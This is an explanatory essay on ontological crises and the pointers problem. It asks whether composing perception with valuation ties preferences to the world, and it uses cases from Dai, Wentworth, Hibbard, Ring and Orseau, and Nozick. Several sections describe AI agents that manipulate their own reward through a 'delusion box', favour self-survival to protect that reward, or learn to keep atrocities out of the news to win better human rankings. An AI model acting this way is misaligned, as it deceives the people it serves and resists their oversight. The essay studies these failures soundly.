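# Can the process that turns the world into a mental map define what an agent cares about?

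## Maps, worlds and what an agent cares about

People have preferences about the world, but they frame them in terms of a mental picture of it. A woman who wants her brother to recover from an illness thinks in terms of brothers and illnesses, which are not concepts in fundamental physics. Her wish is still about her brother, not her picture of him. How can a preference framed this way be about the world, and can the process that turns the world into the picture supply the connection? This question belongs to the theory of agency, the study of what it takes to have goals and act on them. Peter de Blanc gave an early statement of the problem for artificial agents in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011). Whoever gives a machine a goal has to state it in some vocabulary, and the machine may later outgrow that vocabulary.

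Here, an agent is any person or thing that acts to achieve a goal. Its *map* is its internal representation of the world, including the objects and properties it thinks in. The *territory* is the world itself, whether or not the agent represents it correctly. Alfred Korzybski, a Polish-American scholar, popularized the two terms, remarking in 1931 that a map is not the territory. Maps leave things out, contain errors and sometimes include things that do not exist. A map is also part of the territory. A person's beliefs are in their brain, so a full description of the world would include them.

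Every map has an *ontology*, the set of basic things and states it is built from. A street map has roads and junctions, while a geological map of the same town has strata and faults. Someone looking for the shortest road to the station can find it on the street map but not on the geological one, however accurate the geological map is.

### Functions, domains and composition

A *world state* is a complete specification of one way the world could be, including where everything is and who believes what. A *function* is a rule that takes an input and returns an output, and its *domain* is the set of inputs for which it returns one. A *total function* returns an output for every input under consideration, while a *partial function* does so for only some. The square root is partial over the ordinary number line because no number on it gives −4 when multiplied by itself.

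A *utility function* assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. It describes preferences and does not recommend any. According to *Utility function*, an entry on the online reference site Arbital, expected utility theory does not by itself make chocolate ice cream better than vanilla. More than one utility function can fit the same observable choices, and an agent may act consistently with one without storing it anywhere. Most writers on this subject therefore know that a person's "utility function" is a simplified model of the person.

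*Composition* means applying one function to the output of another. Let f stand for the map-forming process, meaning whatever takes a state of the world, w, and yields the agent's map of it. Let V be a function that takes a map and returns a number. The composition of the two is V∘f:

(V∘f)(w) = V(f(w))

V∘f applies f first and then V. Suppose that w is a house with three coins on the floor. The function f turns the house into the list "sofa, dog, coin, coin, coin", V counts the coins on the list, and so V∘f assigns the house a 3. V∘f takes houses as input, even though V itself takes only lists. It has a value for a given house exactly when f returns a list for that house and V accepts that list.

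### The spare-change robot

The best-known example of such a failure comes from Wei Dai (2012), in *Ontological Crisis in Humans*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong. The post describes a robot whose job is to find and collect spare change around its owner's house. The robot's world model treats everyday objects as basic. The objects obey something like high-school physics, and people and pets follow a rudimentary psychology. The robot's utility function takes as input a list of these objects with properties such as shape and colour, which is enough for collecting coins. Then a prankster "upgrades" the world model to one based on modern particle physics. The utility function now receives particles instead of household objects and returns a domain error, which crashes the controlling program.

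Nothing in the house has changed, and the new model describes the coins more accurately than the old one did. It includes the positions and velocities of the particles that make up each coin, but it doesn't identify which particles form a coin. The robot lacks a function from arrangements of particles to lists of household objects. Nobody needed to write one for the old model because it already represented the world as household objects.

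Dai took the term for this predicament, *ontological crisis*, from de Blanc. An agent faces an ontological crisis when its values refer to an ontology that it has replaced with a better one. In de Blanc's example, an agent that models the world with classical physics has the goal of keeping a region of space at a particular temperature, which it calculates from the movement of atoms. Its designers then give it a quantum model. Atoms are not fundamental in that model and may not appear in it at all, so it is no longer obvious how the agent should score any state of the region, even though its original goal was very precise.

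In a follow-up post, *Two More Decision Theory Problems for Humans* (2019), Dai notes that a utility function may also return essentially random values once its inputs leave the region where it gives sensible ones. A robot with that defect would keep working, but towards no particular goal, so the failure would be harder to notice than a crash.

### Why people may resemble the robot

Dai claims that humans are in much the same position, except that the crash has not happened yet. The models people use from day to day contain three kinds of basic entity, which Dai calls Self, Other People and Dumb Matter. Human preferences take these entities as inputs, even though the world does not divide cleanly into them. Dai adds that this applies only to the extent that people have utility functions at all.

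Pain is the central example. In an ordinary person's model of the world, the amount of pain somebody feels works like a tag attached to that person, and preferences about pain depend on that tag. A list of particles with their positions and velocities has no such tag. Selfishness is similar. A human can be selfish by treating the object labelled "SELF" differently from the other objects in the model. An agent whose model contained only particles would first need a detailed description of which particles it was, and it would have to inherit or learn that description.

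People who learn physics still care about pain. Similarly, one commenter on Dai's post noted that learning that apples consist of atoms creates no difficulty in eating them. Dai's explanation is that people keep their old ontology and preferences instead of replacing them, and add rules of thumb that use physics in the limited circumstances where it improves a prediction. Dai thinks this is rather clever, because people don't have to decide exactly which patterns of particle movement constitute pain, or which constitute themselves. This is also the main way people differ from the robot, which no longer had its old model.

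The arrangement is already under some strain. Asked for a serious present-day example, a participant in the same discussion pointed to the uncertainty about whether animals can feel pain that matters morally, and about when a fetus or baby becomes able to. People cannot shrug off doubt about whether a word applies when their values depend on it, as they usually can with the question of whether a marble apple is an apple. Dai expects the strain to become much worse if minds ever run on unfamiliar hardware, exist in many copies, or merge into groups with no clear boundaries between individuals.

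Only some upheavals in a person's beliefs count as ontological crises, and the literature disagrees about which. *Ontological crisis*, a wiki entry on the Alignment Forum, offers a believer's loss of faith in God as a clear human example. Dai doubts that it is one, or at least a severe one, because an ontology of Gods, Self, Other People and Dumb Matter barely changes when the number of gods goes to zero, but has almost nothing in common with an ontology of particles. A commenter replied that the change can be enormous for somebody who derived every duty from what God wants, because that person is left with no duties. Another thought it far harder to discover that something one values is not real than to discover that it is not fundamental. Unlike the former believer, who no longer thinks God exists, the student of physics who cares about pain still has every reason to think that pain exists,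 and has lost only the assumption that it is one of the basic ingredients of the world.

### Two intuitions that collide

John Wentworth (2020), a researcher on the theory of agency, sets out the conflict behind both the robot and the physics student more directly in *The Pointers Problem*. He starts from two intuitions about values and asks how both could be true.

People value the actual state of the world. Somebody who wants other people to be happy would not settle for their looking happy, since people can smile when they are unhappy. A person may hope that someone who went missing ten years ago has since had a good life. That hope concerns the missing person and not any future news, and the person hoping may never learn whether it came true. Tricking someone into thinking that things are going well does not make them go any better.

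The other intuition is that the inputs to people's values are things in their models of the world. People had values long before anyone had heard of quantum fields. They care about friends, trees and cars, and nobody cares about molecules for their own sake. Most of the things people care about are what statisticians call *latent variables*, quantities in a model that someone infers without observing them directly. Another person's happiness is a latent variable, and so is the position of each atom in a tree, since even a perfect reasoner could not work out every position from a video of the tree. Because a model can be wrong about what the world contains, some of the things people value may not exist.

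Both intuitions are hard to give up. If people didn't value the actual world, a comfortable falsehood would be as good as the truth. And we would have to explain how a medieval farmer came to have preferences about arrangements of particles if people's values weren't defined in terms of what their models contain.

De Blanc considers dropping both and attaching value to sensory experience, but finds this unsatisfactory. It might seem simpler, since an agent's senses stay the same when its theory of the world changes. AIXI, a theoretical design for a universal agent by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, works this way, always trying to maximise the values arriving in its reward channel. But an agent's builders care about the changes it makes to its surroundings. A reward signal is only a proxy for those changes, and the agent may learn to manipulate it.

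As Wentworth states them, the two intuitions do not flatly contradict each other. Wentworth grants that the things people value are, in principle, a function of the low-level state of the world. If a friend goes from happy to miserable, something physical has changed. But nobody can write down the function. A commenter on Dai's 2012 post argued that this need not matter, because the map-forming process already exists and one can compose it with a person's judgments. Wentworth treats as open the *pointers problem*, the question of what in the world, if anything, the latent variables in a model correspond to.

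### Four worlds

A single small preference is enough to show where the answers differ. Someone wants a distant friend to be happy, has no other stake in the matter, and may never see the friend again. The answers can be compared across four possible worlds.

| World | The friend | The person's map |
|---|---|---|
| A | Happy | Shows the friend as happy |
| B | Miserable | Shows the friend as happy, because somebody is deceiving the person |
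| C | Happy | None, because the person never existed |
| D | Unclear: minds can be copied and merged | Has a single entry for "my friend" |

World A is the ordinary case, in which the wish comes true and the person knows it. It tests whether an account of preference works at all. This is an easy test, but the robot would fail the equivalent one after its upgrade, because it could not assign any value to an ordinary house with coins on the floor. World A cannot distinguish someone who cares about the friend from someone who cares only about having cheerful beliefs, since both would be pleased with it.

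World B distinguishes those two people. Suppose a third party writes contented letters in the friend's name and the person believes them. The person's map then has the same entry for the friend in B as in A, and only the territory differs. We can use B to test whether an account can rank the two worlds differently, and where the information needed to do so would come from, given that the person in B does not have it and may never get it.

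In world C, nobody is deceived and the friend is doing well, but the person whose wish it was never existed. There is no friendship either, so "the friend" here means the individual who is the friend in the actual world. Someone can hope that a friend would have been all right without them, and can prefer C to a world in which they also never existed and the friend was wretched. Since C contains no map made by the person, and no brain in which one could form, it tests whether the domain of f includes worlds in which the map-forming process never ran. If it doesn't, what does the person's preference between those two worlds consist of?

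In World D, the friend's mind might exist in a thousand copies, most of them content and a few in misery, or it might have merged with a stranger's, so that one mind now remembers both lives. The person's map has only one slot for the friend and one value for how the friend is doing. Even with a complete and correct list of every copy and merger, the person might not know whether the wish had come true. World D tests whether an account can determine which of these minds the preference concerns, or how to weigh them against each other, and whether doing so would identify something the person already wanted or amount to a new decision.

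## The argument that the map-forming process already links preferences to the world

The commenter who appealed to composition under Dai's 2012 post was answering the worry that preferences about friends and pain do not apply to a world of particles. The commenter thought they already do, because the world produces a person's map in a particular way and the person's mind produces a judgement from that map. Together, these steps form one process that starts with the world and ends with a judgement. On this view, people have been judging the world all along, although they could not have described it that way.

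A household thermostat does something similar. Warm air bends a metal strip, which opens a switch that turns the heating off. The shape of the strip serves as a crude map of the room, and the position of the switch as a crude judgement of it. No part of the device represents molecules, but the warmth of the air is the motion of its molecules, so the switch depends on how they move, even if the manufacturer had never heard of them.

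### How the composite works in a person

When the person who wants a distant friend to be happy gets a letter from that friend, the friend's mood has affected what the letter says. The letter reflects light into the person's eyes, and the person's brain ends up with an entry for the friend that reads "happy". The function f describes this process, from the friend to the entry. V describes the next step, in which the brain responds to the entry with pleasure, or with a decision not to worry. The composite V∘f therefore runs from the friend to the response.

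People have to learn much of f. A contributor to the same discussion sketched how an infant might learn the concept of a spoon. The infant sees a silver patch that stays in one piece as it moves. Some of its features tend to appear together, while others seldom do. The infant's brain eventually forms a representation that predicts which features will be visible from each angle, and later one that tracks the spoon while it is hidden. No adult can recite this procedure, but it makes the spoon's position on the map depend on the real spoon's position.

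In this argument, V is just more brain activity whose outcome depends on the state of the map, so the map needs no inner reader. Theories that put maps in the brain sometimes assume such a reader, and if it needs a map of its own, the explanation never ends. The argument also does not need an exact boundary between f and V. Noticing that a friend is putting on a brave face, for example, could count as perception or as evaluation. Moving that step from V to f changes both functions but leaves V∘f the same.

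Composition also suggests a repair for the spare-change robot. Before the prankster's upgrade, the robot would have had a camera and recognition software that turned images of the house into lists of household objects. Since the camera and computer are also made of particles, a good enough particle model could predict which list the old software would have produced for a given arrangement of particles in the house. The old utility function could then score that list. The old machine therefore already implemented a function from particles to household objects, but the upgrade disconnected the utility function from it.

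People don't know most of what their own composite implies, but this does not count against the argument, because a definition can settle questions that its users have never considered. The one-sentence definition of a prime number settles that 247 is not prime, though few people would know this without finding that 247 is 13 × 19. The commenter likewise compared preferences to complicated mathematical definitions, saying that a preference may depend on details of the world that its owner has not yet learned about.

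### Redescribing a judgement and criticising it

The commenter thinks preferences apply to the world from the start, and that learning physics seems to threaten them because people treat two steps as one. A person first redescribes the old judgement in terms of the new theory, and then finds fault with the new description.

Suppose that someone has always felt sorry for animals in pain, and investigators learn that this feeling depends on cries, facial expressions and whether the animal has fur. The person still pities the same animals in the same circumstances, and the investigators have only explained how the pity works. The commenter regards this kind of redescription as trivial for values. It concerns physical brains and the physical world, and it doesn't make any preference meaningless.

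The discomfort starts when the person reads the account. They may dislike that fish get so little of their pity merely because fish are quiet and have no fur. They want to change the procedure but do not know what to change it to, and a more detailed picture of the world makes the choice harder because it offers more alternatives, such as going by nerve endings, brain structure or behaviour. One participant in the discussion proposed weighting another creature's welfare by similarity, measured as the share of one's own actions, thoughts and experiences that the creature has in common with oneself. A creature that shared a quarter of them would get a quarter of the weight. Many other rules are possible, and the person's old feeling of pity does not determine which one to use. The commenter, though, sees this as a problem of improving a preference, which arises only after the change of ontology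 is over.

The distinction fits people better than it fits the robot. The robot crashed at the point of redescription, but people who learn physics keep their old model and can still use it to make judgments while they think about what to revise.

The two stages may not separate as cleanly as the commenter needs. The commenter also holds that when people notice flaws in their judgements, this shows that their preferences covered the newly discovered details all along. If so, a full account of somebody's preferences would have to include both what triggers their pity and how they would correct that response. People do believe that they make mistakes about what they want, and a mistaken response should not count as correct merely because a brain produced it. Physics could in principle describe a brain's actual responses, errors included. Nobody has a comparable account of which responses are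 correct, and a sceptic will say that only the actual ones can be observed. Composing f with V therefore works if V stands for the actual responses, but if V stands for the corrected judgement, nobody has yet identified the process that would take f's output.

### A world with no map in it

Another participant in the thread objected that f must accept any possible state of the world as input if V∘f is to supply preferences over the ways the world could be. The participant could not see what process the commenter might have in mind that would do this.

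World C shows why. In C the friend is happy, but the person who wished for this never existed. Even given a complete description of C, down to the last particle, f has no output, because C doesn't contain that person's brain and so contains no map. V therefore has no input. The same is true of a world in which the person never existed and the friend is wretched. Yet the person can tell us today that they would prefer C to that world.

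The person can imagine C, and the imagined scene is a map with a contented friend on it and no self. V can take that map as input, so the problem does not lie with V. But the person builds the map in the actual world, from memory and imagination, and C plays no part in producing it. Similarly, someone who imagines that 247 is prime must be altering their own model of arithmetic, since there could be no universe where 247 is prime for them to inspect. Imagining C means altering a model of this world, which gives V an input but does not show that f has an output for C.

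Worlds like C matter because many ordinary preferences concern times when the person will have no map. Someone who leaves money to a friend in a will wants the friend to be comfortable afterwards. The person's last map forms before the will takes effect, so it is the same whether the executor pays the friend or steals the money. If the inputs to f are states of the world after the death, f has no output for either outcome. If the inputs are entire histories and f returns the last map the person had, it returns the same map for both, so V∘f ranks payment and theft equally. Neither result matches the person's preference that the friend receive the money.

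The scope of "an arbitrary possible state" is unclear. One ambitious proposal is to extend preferences to every mathematical structure. Whichever physical theory proved correct, the universe would then match some structure that the preferences already covered, so the shock of a new ontology could happen only once. But nobody can say what all the mathematical structures are, since any particular foundation for mathematics covers only some of what mathematicians might invent. A function is total only relative to a set of inputs, and here that set is disputed. The objection holds however the dispute is resolved, because C has the same physics as our world and f already fails there.

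### Whether the reply meets the objection

The commenter answered that a process can exist even if no one can describe it formally. As people learn more about the world, they become able to describe how the judging machinery in their brains depends on it. The commenter thought this was a fair account of what happened after most of the discoveries that changed fundamental physics. On this view, whether preferences in vague everyday concepts can apply to unexpected physics is a separate question from whether anyone can write f down.

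This is a good reply for worlds in which the person exists. A conversation with a friend changes a brain even though nobody can write down how. The reply also holds up against new physics. Human brains exist, so any physical theory that could turn out to be true of our world must allow for them. People's maps will have formed somehow in the universe it describes, so no discovery about the actual world can leave f without an output for it. Learning physics does not shrink the domain of V∘f either, because World C was already outside it before anyone knew about atoms.

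But the problem in C is that there is no map, not that a description is missing. Even someone who knew every physical fact about C, and everything about how human brains form maps, would have no map to report. Similarly, a house without a thermostat has no thermostat reading. We can ask what a thermostat would register if someone installed one, but then we are asking about a different house.

The history of physics cannot fill this gap, because people with working brains made all its discoveries, and all of them were about this world. The record also leaves open whether people's values stayed the same. Perhaps people today value human beings just as their medieval ancestors did, and have merely learned that human beings consist of atoms. Or perhaps their ancestors valued creatures with immortal souls, and later generations used the word "human" for a different concept. If so, in some of the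 transitions that look smooth in retrospect, one set of values replaced another. The evidence for successful redescription is better within a single lifetime, because the same brain makes the judgments before and after.

### Three readings of "the process"

Much of the disagreement depends on what f is supposed to be. "The process that produces a person's map" can mean at least three things, and each gives f a different domain.

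They can mean the brain's actual causal history, the particular letters, lessons and chemical reactions that led to the map the person now has. Some such history took place, which is why the composition argument can seem too obvious to dispute. But this history supplies maps only for the states the world was really in during the person's life, so it is not yet a function over possible worlds. This excludes far more than C, because a preference compares alternatives and at most one of them is ever actual. If A is the actual world, the history provides a map for A but none for B, so it cannot support even the simple wish that the friend be happy and not miserable. It also leaves open whether f starts with the letter, with the infant who learned to recognise faces, or with the evolution of eyes. Nor does it settle which event at the other end is the judgement, since people say one thing and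 do another, or give different answers on different days.

An explanation of how a thermostat works covers what the device would do at other temperatures, not just what it has done. Similarly, f(w) could be what this brain would represent if it were in world w, which is probably closest to what the commenter meant. On this reading, f is defined for every world in which the person exists, and for any other world where a brain could function if somebody put it there. That includes both A and B, but f assigns them the same map, which creates a separate difficulty about deception.

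Transplanting the brain into C is more awkward, because the person would then exist there and the world would no longer be C. The outcome also depends on unspecified choices, such as whether the brain arrives as a newborn's or an adult's, how far from the friend it arrives, and whether it has an hour or fifty years to look around. If it keeps its present memories, it will remember a friendship that never happened in C, and the person may be so distressed at being a stranger that they barely notice the friend's happiness. In a universe whose physics does not permit chemistry, the brain would not last long enough to represent anything.

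One could instead leave the brain where it is and hand it a description of C. A complete description would list every particle, though, and no human being could take it in. Somebody would have to condense it into a sentence such as "your friend is doing well". To do that, they would need to know which particles make up the friend and which arrangements of them count as doing well. That is the very function that was missing at the outset. (Replacing the human with a thinker who could take in the full list is a different proposal.)

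The third possibility is to let f(w) be the map that would be accurate in w, regardless of what map any brain would form. This version accepts C, since an accurate map of C shows a happy friend and no trace of the person. It also distinguishes A from B. But it does not specify what accuracy requires. A street map and a geological map of the same town can both be accurate, so accuracy alone does not determine which one V should receive. We could require the map to use the person's own vocabulary, but then we would need a rule for when an entry such as "friend" or "happy" is correct.

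The same obstacle appears in the theory of artificial agents. AIXI, Hutter's design for a universal agent, considers every program that might predict its sensory inputs. To make a variant of AIXI maximise the number of diamonds, a designer would need to identify what represents diamonds in each program, and no general rule exists for doing so, even in programs that predict the inputs successfully. Wentworth's pointers problem is the same difficulty for human concepts. So the accurate-map version of f has the widest domain of the three, but it assumes the correspondence between map and world that composition had to supply.

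The argument is most persuasive when f first means a causal history and later means an accurate map. Some physical process obviously leads from the world to each person's map, and it is nearly as obvious that a wish for a friend's happiness applies to worlds like C. But these facts concern different functions, and the existence of one function does not establish the existence of the other.

### How many functions fit one brain

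The composition argument proves that a link exists in the actual world. A person's judgements depend on the territory through the map, and will continue to do so whatever physicists discover. If f includes what the brain would do in other circumstances, the link extends to a range of other worlds in which the person exists, though how far it extends depends on how one specifies those circumstances.

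Outside that range, many functions fit the workings of the brain equally well. Suppose V returns only two values, good and bad, and there are ten possible worlds in which the person never existed. There are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, ways to assign values to those worlds, and each gives a total function that agrees with the person's brain wherever the brain delivers a judgement. C is better than the world without the person where the friend is wretched in 256 of these functions, worse in another 256, and tied with it in the remaining 512. One response is to leave the ten worlds without values, if a partial function is enough for an agent's purposes. Another is to add a principle that selects one of the 1,024 functions, such as a preference for simple rules or for agreement with what the person now says about such worlds. The added principle, not the process that forms the person's map, would then determine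 what the person wants in C.

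## Whether judging worlds through a mind favours worlds in which it is deceived

Suppose f(w) is the map that the person's own perception and reasoning would produce in world w. Then V∘f has two consequences that few people would say describe what they want.

One is that two worlds that produce the same map must receive the same value:

If f(A) = f(B), then V(f(A)) = V(f(B)).

This follows because V's only input is the map. Suppose the forged letters in World B are so convincing that the person's map matches the one in World A in every entry, including the entry for how far to trust the letters. V∘f then ranks the two worlds equally, no matter how miserable the friend becomes, because it assigns no value, good or bad, to anything that doesn't affect the map.

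The other consequence is that an agent can raise V∘f by corrupting f. Suppose the friend is miserable and the person knows it. An entry of "happy" is worth 1 and "miserable" is worth 0. A month's visit would cheer the friend up with probability 0.6, but the trouble involved would subtract 0.1, so its expected score is 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5. Alternatively, the person could pay a forger to write cheerful letters and a hypnotist to erase the memory of doing so. If this always works and subtracts only 0.05, it scores 0.95. An agent that maximised V∘f would therefore choose the deception, even if V ranked the happiness of friends above everything else.

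The plan needs the hypnotist because f includes how the person forms beliefs. If the person remembered hiring the forger, their mental map would still contain a miserable friend after they read the letters.

### Atrocities that stay out of the news

A mind can be deceived in this way even if nobody sets out to deceive it. *The Pointers Problem* opens with an AI system that is trying to find out what a person wants. Nobody can inspect a whole world, so the system shows the person pictures from several possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. In one of these worlds, a genocide is quietly happening in an obscure country. Unless the system already treats the genocide as important enough to point out, the person probably won't notice it and will rank that world about the same as a similar world without a genocide.

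Some pictures may show mass graves, most likely in news broadcasts, since that is how such information usually spreads. The person ranks those worlds low. But the system could avoid the low rankings either by preventing massacres or by keeping them out of the news, and it may conclude that the person prefers censorship. If prevention requires a tax that shows up in the pictures and censorship requires no tax, the censored world will rank above the peaceful one.

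According to Wentworth, the system has confused the person's utility with the person's estimate of it. Selecting worlds by their estimated value favours anything that makes the estimate too high, and hearing too little bad news does this very effectively.

An obvious fix is for the system to describe the actions it could take and ask the person to rank those instead. Wentworth thinks this might work for an ideal reasoner who had unlimited computing power and an accurate model of the world, and who knew where each action fitted into that model. Real people cannot work out all the effects of an action, and their models contain errors. Their models may also have no place for some actions, as a premodern thinker's would have had none for genetic engineering. Their rankings would still be estimates, with errors that the system could exploit.

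### The delusion box

An agent with enough control over its surroundings may be able to interfere with its own senses. Ring and Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011) studies this possibility with idealised agents modelled on AIXI. At each step the agent sends an action to its environment and receives an observation. A programmable filter, the *delusion box*, sits between the agent and the rest of the environment. One part of each action affects the world beyond the box, and the other part is a program, d, for the box to run. If the world sends out an observation o, the agent receives d(o). At the start d leaves every observation unchanged. The agent does not know about the box in advance, but Ring and Orseau assume that it has explored enough to become as confident as necessary that the box exists.

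They compare four agents with different aims. The reinforcement-learning agent maximises a reward between 0 and 1 that arrives as part of each observation, so it can program the box to deliver a reward of 1 every time. Let P be the probability it gives to the box's existence, and r̄ its average reward without the box. Using the box is worth at least P per step, and leaving it alone is worth at most P·r̄ + (1 − P). The agent will therefore use the box, at the latest, once

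P > 1/(2 − r̄).

An agent that earns 0.5 on average gives in by the time it is two-thirds sure that the box exists. One that earns 0.9 may hold out until it is about 91% sure.

The goal-seeking agent scores once, when its observations match its goal, and every step of delay halves the score. It uses the box if faking the right observations takes fewer steps than achieving the goal. If the fake takes three steps and the real achievement takes ten, the box becomes worthwhile once the chance that the fake works exceeds 1/128. The prediction-seeking agent scores by predicting its next observation correctly, which is hard in the real world but easy when the agent has programmed the sequence of observations.

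Only the knowledge-seeking agent behaves as its designers would hope. It tries to rule out as many theories of its environment as it can, so it learns most from observations it did not expect. It can learn little about the world beyond the box from the output of its own program. Ring and Orseau argue that an ideal agent of this type will not use the box consistently. They give arguments for these results rather than complete proofs, and conclude that the other three agents have no inherent interest in their environment.

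"Delusion" is a slightly misleading word for what happens to the reinforcement-learning agent. The agent changes only its reward and can leave the rest of its observations intact, so it may know exactly what it is doing. It does not need to deceive itself, because it values the reward number and not a belief about where the number came from. An agent that maximised V∘f would have to corrupt its beliefs as well as its inputs. That makes the plan more complicated but gives the agent no reason to reject it.

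An agent with a perfect fake reward might still act. Ring and Orseau also consider environments that can alter the agent's program. They argue that, in a simplified case, the best strategy for the reinforcement-learning agent is the same as for an agent that cares only about its own survival, because the only remaining threat to its reward is the loss of its reward-seeking program.

### Scoring the predicted world

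When deciding whether to hire the forger, the person knows what the letters will conceal. An agent can use that knowledge if it predicts outcomes with its present model and scores them with its present utility function, ignoring how pleasing its later map would be. The present model predicts that the forger's plan will leave the friend miserable and the reader of the letters content. The friend's misery is worth 0, so the plan scores −0.05 after costs. The visit still scores 0.5, so the person chooses to visit.

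In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2011) developed this reply for agents that have to learn their models. The opening example is Hibbard's own dogs, which are out of sight but probably in the kitchen and, since they are quiet, probably resting. Hibbard cares about their happiness and judges them reasonably happy without observing them. Watching a film does not upset such judgements, because its events update a model of a make-believe world, not the model of the real one.

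The formal version has two steps. The agent first takes its history h, a record of all its actions and observations, and finds the most probable model q that explains it, giving simpler models a higher prior probability. It then calculates

u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) · u_q(h, z),

where the sum runs over each possible history z of the model's internal states, including those the agent cannot observe. In the friend's case, one z contains a happy friend who writes honest letters, and another contains a miserable friend and a forger.

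Hibbard tested the idea on two very small environments. One has three on/off variables that follow a fixed pattern, except that on each step one of them has a 1% chance of breaking it. The agent can observe two of the variables and scores a point whenever its action matches the third. It can also overwrite its own observations. Hibbard shows that an agent that has learned the environment will not do this, because it would lose track of the pattern and make worse guesses about the hidden variable. In the other, the agent has to predict a variable it can observe. It averages 0.875 points per step if it keeps watching and 0.5 if it blinds itself. The agent needs the record of its own actions here to work out which observations it has faked.

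An agent might still get round this by rewriting its utility function so that fake observations counted as success. Hibbard proves that the agent would not choose to do this, because it would judge the change by its current function. The proof assumes that the environment cannot tamper with the agent's program and that the agent changes itself only when the change is a strict improvement.

Daniel Dewey's *Learning What to Value* (2011) deals with agents that are unsure what their utility function should be. As Hibbard describes it, the agent assigns each candidate function a probability based on the behaviour it has observed. Suppose it gives 90% to a function that values the friend's happiness and 10% to one that values cheerful letters. Leaving aside the effort involved, forging cheerful letters while the friend remained miserable would score 0.1. A visit that cured the misery and led to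 honest cheerful letters would score 1.

Scoring predictions this way means an agent no longer benefits from deceiving itself, at least if its present model is sound. It doesn't make the agent value truth for its own sake. Hibbard's agents keep observing because their scores depend on tracking something that changes unpredictably. Hibbard points out that in a deterministic environment, an agent with an accurate model would gain nothing from further observation. He also acknowledges that two examples don't prove the result for agents in general.

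If the person has done the same things and read the same letters in A and B, then h is the same in both, and so are the person's map and u(h). Somebody who is 95% sure that the letters are genuine will calculate 0.95 in either world. But u_q(h, z) is 1 if the friend is happy and 0 if the friend is miserable, so the utility function still ranks A above B, even though the person cannot tell which of them is actual.

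The utility function can do this only if the model contains something that counts as the friend and something that counts as happiness. The designer of a learning agent cannot know in advance what its model will look like, so Hibbard's utility functions begin as specifications, such as descriptions or photographs, which the agent must match to structures in the model. For example, an agent that scores 1 when "John Smith is healthy" has to find both John Smith and his health in its model. In the first toy environment, the specification is "the variable that the agent does not observe". The learned model has exactly one such variable, but a different model might have had several or none.

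Hibbard assumes a matching procedure exists but does not supply one. Hibbard argues that the approach should work in the physical world, because designers know enough about it to write good specifications, but not in every environment. An agent that finds no match either fails or keeps looking, so a model-based utility function would not have saved the spare-change robot after its upgrade. The model must also be accurate, and *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, a short note on the method, gives the example of someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer. Hibbard's agent can resist the forger only if someone has already supplied the link between "my friend" and the world, which composition was meant to provide.

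### The experience machine

Ranking B equal to A is a defect only if people care about more than their own experience. Robert Nozick devised the standard test of this in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He imagined a machine that could give someone any experience they liked, such as that of writing a great novel or making a friend, by stimulating their brain through electrodes while they floated in a tank. He asked whether you would connect yourself to it for life.

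Nozick tightened the conditions in a 1989 version, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* quotes. Users forget that they chose to enter, so the knowledge cannot spoil their pleasure. Trustworthy beings from another galaxy offer machines to everybody, so nobody has to stay outside to help others. The machine thus combines what the forger and the hypnotist do, and an agent that judges worlds by V∘f should enter it if its V favours a pleasant map. Nozick expected most people to refuse.

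Most people prefer reality to Nozick's experience machine, at least when they first hear the offer. In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, Weijers (2013) gave Nozick's 1974 scenario to first-year marketing and philosophy students, and 66 of 79 (84%) preferred reality. Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven found in 2018 that 71% refused the machine when given a shorter version of the scenario.

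Some of these refusals have little to do with the value of reality. About a third of the students who turned down Weijers's machine had not accepted the terms of the story. Some worried, for example, that the machine might break down. In a 2018 study by Guido Löhr, 46% of the philosophers who chose reality had similar trouble accepting the terms, compared with 39% of the laypeople who chose it. People may also refuse because of *status quo bias*, an irrational preference for leaving things as they are.

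Felipe De Brigard tested for this bias in 2010 by reversing the choice. In his story, as The Chronicle of Higher Education retells it, a man tells you that your brain was connected to an experience machine by mistake and that your whole life so far has been a computer program. He asks whether you would like to disconnect. De Brigard gave each version of the story to 24 students. When the story left out any details of life outside the machine, 54% chose reality. The figure was 50% if they would wake up as a multimillionaire artist in Monaco, and 13% if they would wake up in a maximum-security prison.

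The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports only the 13% and does not mention the prison, which makes status quo bias look stronger than it was. The version without details is a fairer comparison. If people wanted only to keep the life they had, about 84% should have stayed in the machine, the same share that stayed out of Nozick's, but only 46% did. Even with a margin of error of about 20 percentage points in a sample of 24, some people seem to have wanted reality enough to give up a familiar life for it. However, the two figures come from different groups of students, who read different wording.

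In De Brigard's design, leaving the machine also means losing everyone you know. Basil Smith raised this objection in 2011, and Weijers accepts that this loss may have exaggerated the apparent bias.

Weijers tried to reduce status quo bias by asking about a stranger called Boris, who has unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half in reality. Nearly all his most enjoyable experiences came from the machine. Boris must now choose one or the other for good, and will not remember choosing. Respondents had to say what was best for Boris himself, ignoring any effect on his family, his friends or society. About 55% of 77 students chose the machine, compared with 16% for Nozick's version. In *Experience Machine Experiments*, Weijers (2018) attributes about 16 points of this roughly 40-point difference to removing distracting details from the story, 12 to choosing for a stranger, and 12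 to the half-and-half history. The half-and-half history, the change aimed most directly at status quo bias, therefore explains less than a third of the difference.

Boris's machine is also far more enjoyable than his real life, so somebody could value reality and still think this much pleasure outweighs it. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, therefore told 81 online workers that Boris would be equally happy either way, and 73 chose reality. Of the eight who chose the machine, seven gave explanations suggesting they had ticked the wrong box or still thought the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

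The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that Rowland did not let people answer that the two lives were equally good. Rowland's partial reply is that people who saw no difference should have split about evenly between the options, and that only one of the 73 wrote that it made no difference. But the survey cannot show how much reality matters to people. If people give up nothing by choosing reality, even a slight suspicion that it has value is enough reason to choose it. Together, the surveys suggest that many people give contact with reality some weight but will trade it for enough pleasure, whereas V∘f gives it no weight.

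Hindriks and Douven also offered people a pill instead of the machine, and acceptance rose from 29% to 53%. The pill makes life feel better without changing how the world appears. In the composition argument's terms, it alters only V, whereas the machine alters f. People may be more willing to feel unduly cheerful about an accurate map than to have a false one. Pills are also more familiar than tanks and electrodes, which could explain some of the difference.

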